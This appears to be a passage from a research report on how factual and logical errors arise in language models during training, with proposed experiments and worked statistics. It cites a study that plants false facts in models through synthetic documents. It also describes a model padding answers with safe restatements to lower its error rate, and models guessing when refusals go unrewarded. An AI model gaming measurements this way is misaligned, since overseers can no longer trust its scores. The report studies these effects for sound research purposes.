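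Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, come closest to studying factual and logical error in one framework. They represent knowledge as a graph, with people or things as nodes and relations as links, and train small models to find paths through it. In one experiment, the prompt listed some of the links in a ten-node graph, and the model had to find a path using only those. Early in training, the models often used links that existed in the full graph but not in the prompt. For instance, if the prompt links John to Kim and Kim to Scott, a model might go straight from John to Scott because that link had appeared elsewhere in its training. The models later learned to follow the prompt, but not when trained on only 0.1% of the examples.

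In another experiment, models had to find paths through graphs of 1,000 nodes from memory. Their accuracy became almost perfect and then fell as training continued, in one case from 97% to 85%. The models had begun to skip nodes and output direct links that did not exist between nodes that often appeared near each other on the same path.

By the definitions used here, ignoring the supplied links is closest to a logical error, because the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Inventing a link is a factual error. The results are only weak evidence that pretraining first reduces logical errors and later adds factual ones, because the two kinds of error came from different models trained on different graphs. The factual errors also grew as the models trained repeatedly on the same paths, whereas developers usually repeat most pretraining text far less.

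Small models also make mistakes simply because they are small. Krestnikov's smallest model, with 3.5 million weights, assigned only 64.1% of the probability to the right answers on one test, even after training on text with no false rule. As a check on a larger scale, researchers could add synthetic documents to the training of a model that already has ordinary knowledge. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), a model typically began to accept a planted false fact after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents about it, with more documents needed for less plausible facts. Such an experiment would be more realistic, but what the model had already learned would affect how easily it learned each falsehood.

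### Tuning on planted errors

To test the unnoticed-error explanation, researchers could start with a set of good answers and make two damaged copies of each, one with a false statement and one with an invalid inference. They would pair each copy with the original and have four groups choose the better answer in each pair:

- raters with no help
- raters who can search the web
- raters with a program that checks logic
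- an answer key that always prefers the original

Researchers would then tune four copies of the same model, one on each set of raters' choices, and measure the rates of factual and logical error. If searching raised the share of false dates that raters notice from 20% to 80%, for example, raters would prefer the original in about 90% of pairs instead of 60%, which would give tuning a much clearer signal about dates.

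If unnoticed errors are the cause, search should mainly reduce factual errors and the logic program should mainly reduce logical ones. The copy tuned on the answer key should do best on both. The explanations that start with pretraining predict that some errors will remain even in that copy. A model can't learn a missing birthday from pairs about other people, although it may learn to say "I don't know". If that reply scores no better than a wrong answer under the key, the rewarded-guessing explanation predicts more guessing. The truth-validity explanation predicts that any logical errors left in the copy tuned on the key will be mostly in arguments where truth and validity differ.

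The closest existing experiment is in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (Amjith, Dusad and colleagues, 2025). It used reinforcement learning, without raters, to train Qwen3-4B on 500 mathematics problems. Some problems came with the beginning of a solution that contained one planted error, either in calculation or in reasoning. The model earned a reward only if it got the final answer right, so it had to recover from the error.

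On 100 new problems with planted errors, the model trained on both clean problems and problems with planted errors got 24% right, compared with 19% for the model trained only on clean problems and 20% for the original model. The five-answer gain over clean-only training could easily be chance, because each score has a standard error of about four percentage points. Both trained models got 41% right on ordinary problems. The paper also reports that reasoning errors were more useful for training than calculation errors.

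The study also classifies errors differently from this report. Its example of a planted error gives the angle in a regular polygon with *n* sides as 180*n*/(*n* − 2) degrees, when the correct formula is 180(*n* − 2)/*n*. This report counts that as a factual error because it is a false statement. The experiment shows that a reward for right answers might teach a model to recover from errors, but it doesn't show which kinds of error raters would leave in place.

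In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 4,600 mathematical solutions, some of them damaged. The table shows the models' average scores on four tests.

| Training examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2 |
| Correct solutions | 66.3 |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
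| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |

(The paper prints an average of 56.7 for the model with no extra training, but its four scores average 54.2.)

Replacing digits makes many inferences invalid as well as making statements false, and shuffling every step damages a solution much more than one fallacy would. The results therefore don't establish that false statements in training do little harm and bad logic does a lot. The tests measured only mathematics, so they also can't show whether the models stated more falsehoods.

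The harm may depend more on whether an error spreads. Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, trained a model with 410 million weights on worked sums. It learned addition perfectly even when 70% of the digits in each solution were random, as long as the mistakes didn't change later steps. Mistakes that carried into later steps did more damage, even at lower rates. Researchers planting a false date would therefore have to decide whether the rest of the answer should depend on it, and make the same choice for invalid inferences.

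Writing style is another possible confound. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that small models learned more from a larger model's solutions than from correct human ones, even when all the larger model's final answers were wrong. They suggest that a model learns more easily from text similar to its own writing, and that the wrong solutions still contained many good steps. Correctness did matter on a harder number puzzle, where Gemma 2 2B scored 36% after training on correct solutions and 16% after training on incorrect ones.

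If a person planted the false statements and a model planted the fallacies, a difference in results could come from the writing rather than the type of error. Tuning might also teach the model to avoid signs of editing. Slightly rewording the original answers would mean that both versions in each pair had been edited. Making the two kinds of error equally serious would be harder. For example, a false conclusion about a drug is more serious than a founding date that is off by a year.

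### Both error rates at every checkpoint

The explanations predict changes at different times in training. Researchers could test them by giving the same matched questions to checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from pretraining, fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

| Explanation | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Sparse-fact | During pretraining, errors about rare facts fall slowly, after errors in common inferences have levelled off |
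| Copied-error | Common misconceptions and fallacies increase as the model learns its training text |
| Truth-validity association | Errors on arguments where truth and validity disagree persist through pretraining, while other logical errors fall |
| Frequent-association | Wrong answers increasingly favour common associations during pretraining |
| Unnoticed-error | Errors that raters miss persist or increase at preference tuning |
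| Rewarded-guessing | Refusals fall and factual errors rise wherever scoring gives no credit for "I don't know" |

Frequent testing can reveal changes that a single test at the end would miss. Wang and colleagues tested their models every 1,000 training steps. At moderate error rates in the training text, the models first learned the format, then reasoned step by step, then went through a mixed period and finally ignored their written reasoning. Anyone who tested only the finished models could have concluded that they had never learned to use that reasoning.

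The effect of a tuning method can also depend on the pretraining that came before it. Dai and colleagues tuned checkpoints that had reached 85%, 75% and 68% accuracy after one, three and six passes through the training paths. Fine-tuning on examples raised accuracy by at most about 20 points, and sometimes made the latest checkpoint much worse. Reinforcement learning that rewarded real links raised accuracy by up to 30 points and was more reliable. Results from one model may therefore not hold for another.

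To see how researchers would compare the changes, take some invented results from before and after preference tuning:

| | Before | After | Change in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 20% | 26% | +6 | 1.30 |
| Logical errors | 10% | 11% | +1 | 1.10 |

A difference-in-differences analysis subtracts one change from the other:

(26 − 20) − (11 − 10) = 5 percentage points.

Suppose each of the four percentages comes from 2,000 independent items. The standard error of the result is then

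√[(0.20 × 0.80 + 0.26 × 0.74 + 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.11 × 0.89) ÷ 2,000] ≈ 0.016,

or about 1.6 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.8 to 8.2 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

Factual errors became 1.30 times as common and logical errors 1.10 times as common. Dividing 1.30 by 1.10 gives 1.18, with a 95% interval from about 0.95 to 1.46. Because that interval includes 1, which would mean equal proportional growth, the 8,000 items don't give clear evidence that the ratios differ, although they do give clear evidence of a difference in percentage points.

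The two scales can even give opposite results. If logical errors had risen from 10% to 14%, they would have gained fewer points than factual errors (4 against 6) but grown by a larger proportion (1.40 against 1.30). Points better show how many extra mistakes readers will meet, while ratios are more useful for testing whether training multiplies one rate more than the other. Researchers should choose a scale before they see the results, so that they can't pick the one that supports the explanation they prefer.

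The standard error also assumes that the items are independent. If each answer supplies ten claims, and errors within an answer have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 1.7. The 5-point result then has a standard error of 2.7 points, so chance could more easily explain it. Tighidet and colleagues account for this by resampling whole documents instead of single questions when they calculate confidence intervals. Using the same questions before and after tuning usually helps, because it removes some of the variation in difficulty.

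Subtracting the change in logical errors also doesn't remove tuning's other effects. If the model learns to follow instructions better, for example, both error rates may fall, but not necessarily by the same amount. Researchers could give another copy the same amount of extra training on answers chosen without regard to preference, and compare the two copies. Early checkpoints may also fail without making either kind of error, because they can't yet follow the question format. Showing them a few solved examples would help them follow it.

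### Threats to measurement

The calculation above treats every label as correct. In practice, a grader finds some share *s* of the real errors and wrongly marks some share *f* of the correct items, so

measured rate = *s* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate).

Researchers can correct for *s* and *f* if they stay the same, but tuning may make errors harder to spot. Suppose the true rate of logical errors rises from 10% to 15%, while graders find only 40% of them instead of 60% because the writing is more persuasive. With no false alarms, the measured rate is 6% both times, so the increase is hidden. To detect this, researchers could plant known errors in answers from every checkpoint and see how many the graders find.

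High agreement between graders can also mislead, since most steps contain no error. Two graders who each mark 5% of steps as errors at random will agree on about 90.5% of steps. If two graders mark errors at that same rate but agree on 95% of steps, they have achieved just under half of the possible improvement over chance. Their Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is 0.47.

Graders also need clear definitions. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) separates invalid inferences, such as going from "if A then B" to "if B then A", from calculation mistakes. But its "conceptual" category covers both missing facts and misused theorems, so an experiment using these labels would need to split that category into factual and logical errors. Graders also can't rely on the final answer, because it can be right even when the reasoning is bad.

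A model that learns to add 20 safe restatements of the question to an answer with 20 claims halves its error rate per opportunity without making fewer errors. Researchers could avoid this by scoring only the claims and inferences that the question requires. Length also matters when they measure probabilities instead of written answers. Krestnikov's consistent false solutions were on average about half a character shorter than the correct ones, which made them slightly more probable. In the smallest model, correct solutions had 43.5% of the probability overall but 46.7% when all the solutions to a problem were equally long.

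A model's error rate depends partly on how often it refuses to answer. Suppose a model answers 500 of 1,000 questions before tuning and gets 100 wrong, then answers all 1,000 after tuning and gets 260 wrong. Its error rate rises from 20% to 26% of the questions it attempts, but from 10% to 26% of all the questions. The model may have become no worse at the original 500 and guessed at the rest. Reporting right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately for the same questions, before and after tuning, would show what happened.

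A vague answer falls between an answer and a refusal. *It's All Training* (2026), which describes models trained entirely on synthetic text, points out that a useful model should give the right century when it doesn't know the date. Counting false claims would reward these answers, but it would also reward a model for never being specific. The wording of a test can also affect refusals. Tighidet and colleagues asked reasoning questions that called for information a document didn't contain. Switching to invented names lowered OLMo-3-7B-Think's score on these questions by 5.5 points and raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's by 4.2 points.

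Language models can grade far more answers than people can, and they do well when they have an answer key. The judge that Tighidet and colleagues used agreed with people on all 200 answers in their check, which makes an error rate above about 1.5% unlikely. But it only had to decide whether a short answer meant the same as the correct one. A judge without a key may make the same mistakes it is supposed to find. It will accept a false statement if it learned the same misconception as the model it is grading, or a bad argument if it is also biased toward believable conclusions.

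Asking the same judge several times may not help. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared models with reasoning on and off, and in all ten comparisons their wrong answers coincided more often when reasoning was on. A judge could likewise give the same wrong verdict every time. Using judges from different developers might catch more errors, though these models may have learned from much of the same text. A judge could check facts against a source, and a logic program could replace the judge for simple inferences. A program can mark tests made of invented facts and short arguments, so they need no judge, but they are the least like what people usually ask for.
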